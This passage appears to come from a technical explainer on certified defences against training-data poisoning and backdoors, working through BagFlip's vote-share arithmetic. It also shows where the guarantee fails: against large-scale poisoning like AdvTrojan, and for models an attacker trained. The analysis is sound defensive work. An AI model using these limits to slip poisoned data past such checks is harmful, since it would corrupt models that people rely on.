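Suppose also that each feature of the input is 0 or 1, that the noise flips each feature with a probability of 10%, and that the attacker can change one feature. Before the attack, the noisy feature has its original value 90% of the time and the opposite value 10% of the time. The attack reverses these figures, so any vote that depended on the rarer value can become nine times as common. If a share $b$ of the votes originally went against the leading class, that share can grow to at most $9b+0.049$. The prediction can't change as long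 as

$$9b+0.049<0.5,$$

which requires $b$ to be below about 5.0%. The leading class therefore needs at least 95% of the votes.

BagFlip's own calculation is tighter because the method also flips features in the training data. A bag that contains a changed example can then still match one drawn from the original data, so the defender doesn't have to treat every vote from such bags as lost.

The guarantee takes a lot of computation because the defender must train many models to estimate the true vote shares. To show with 99.9% confidence that the leading class has at least 95% of the votes, the simplified version needs at least 135 models if they all agree, and more if any disagree.

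It also weakens quickly as the attacker is allowed to change more. If the attacker can change two features of the input, votes against the leading class can become 81 times as common, so the leading class needs more than 99.4% of the votes. Stronger noise reduces this factor but hides more of the input and makes the models less accurate.

Poisoning on the scale described for AdvTrojan would far exceed these limits. If the attacker changed 10% of the training examples, only about 0.5% of the 50-draw bags would contain none of them, and the simplified certificate would fail. The guarantee also requires the defender to draw the bags and train the models, so it can't protect someone who downloads a model that the attacker trained.
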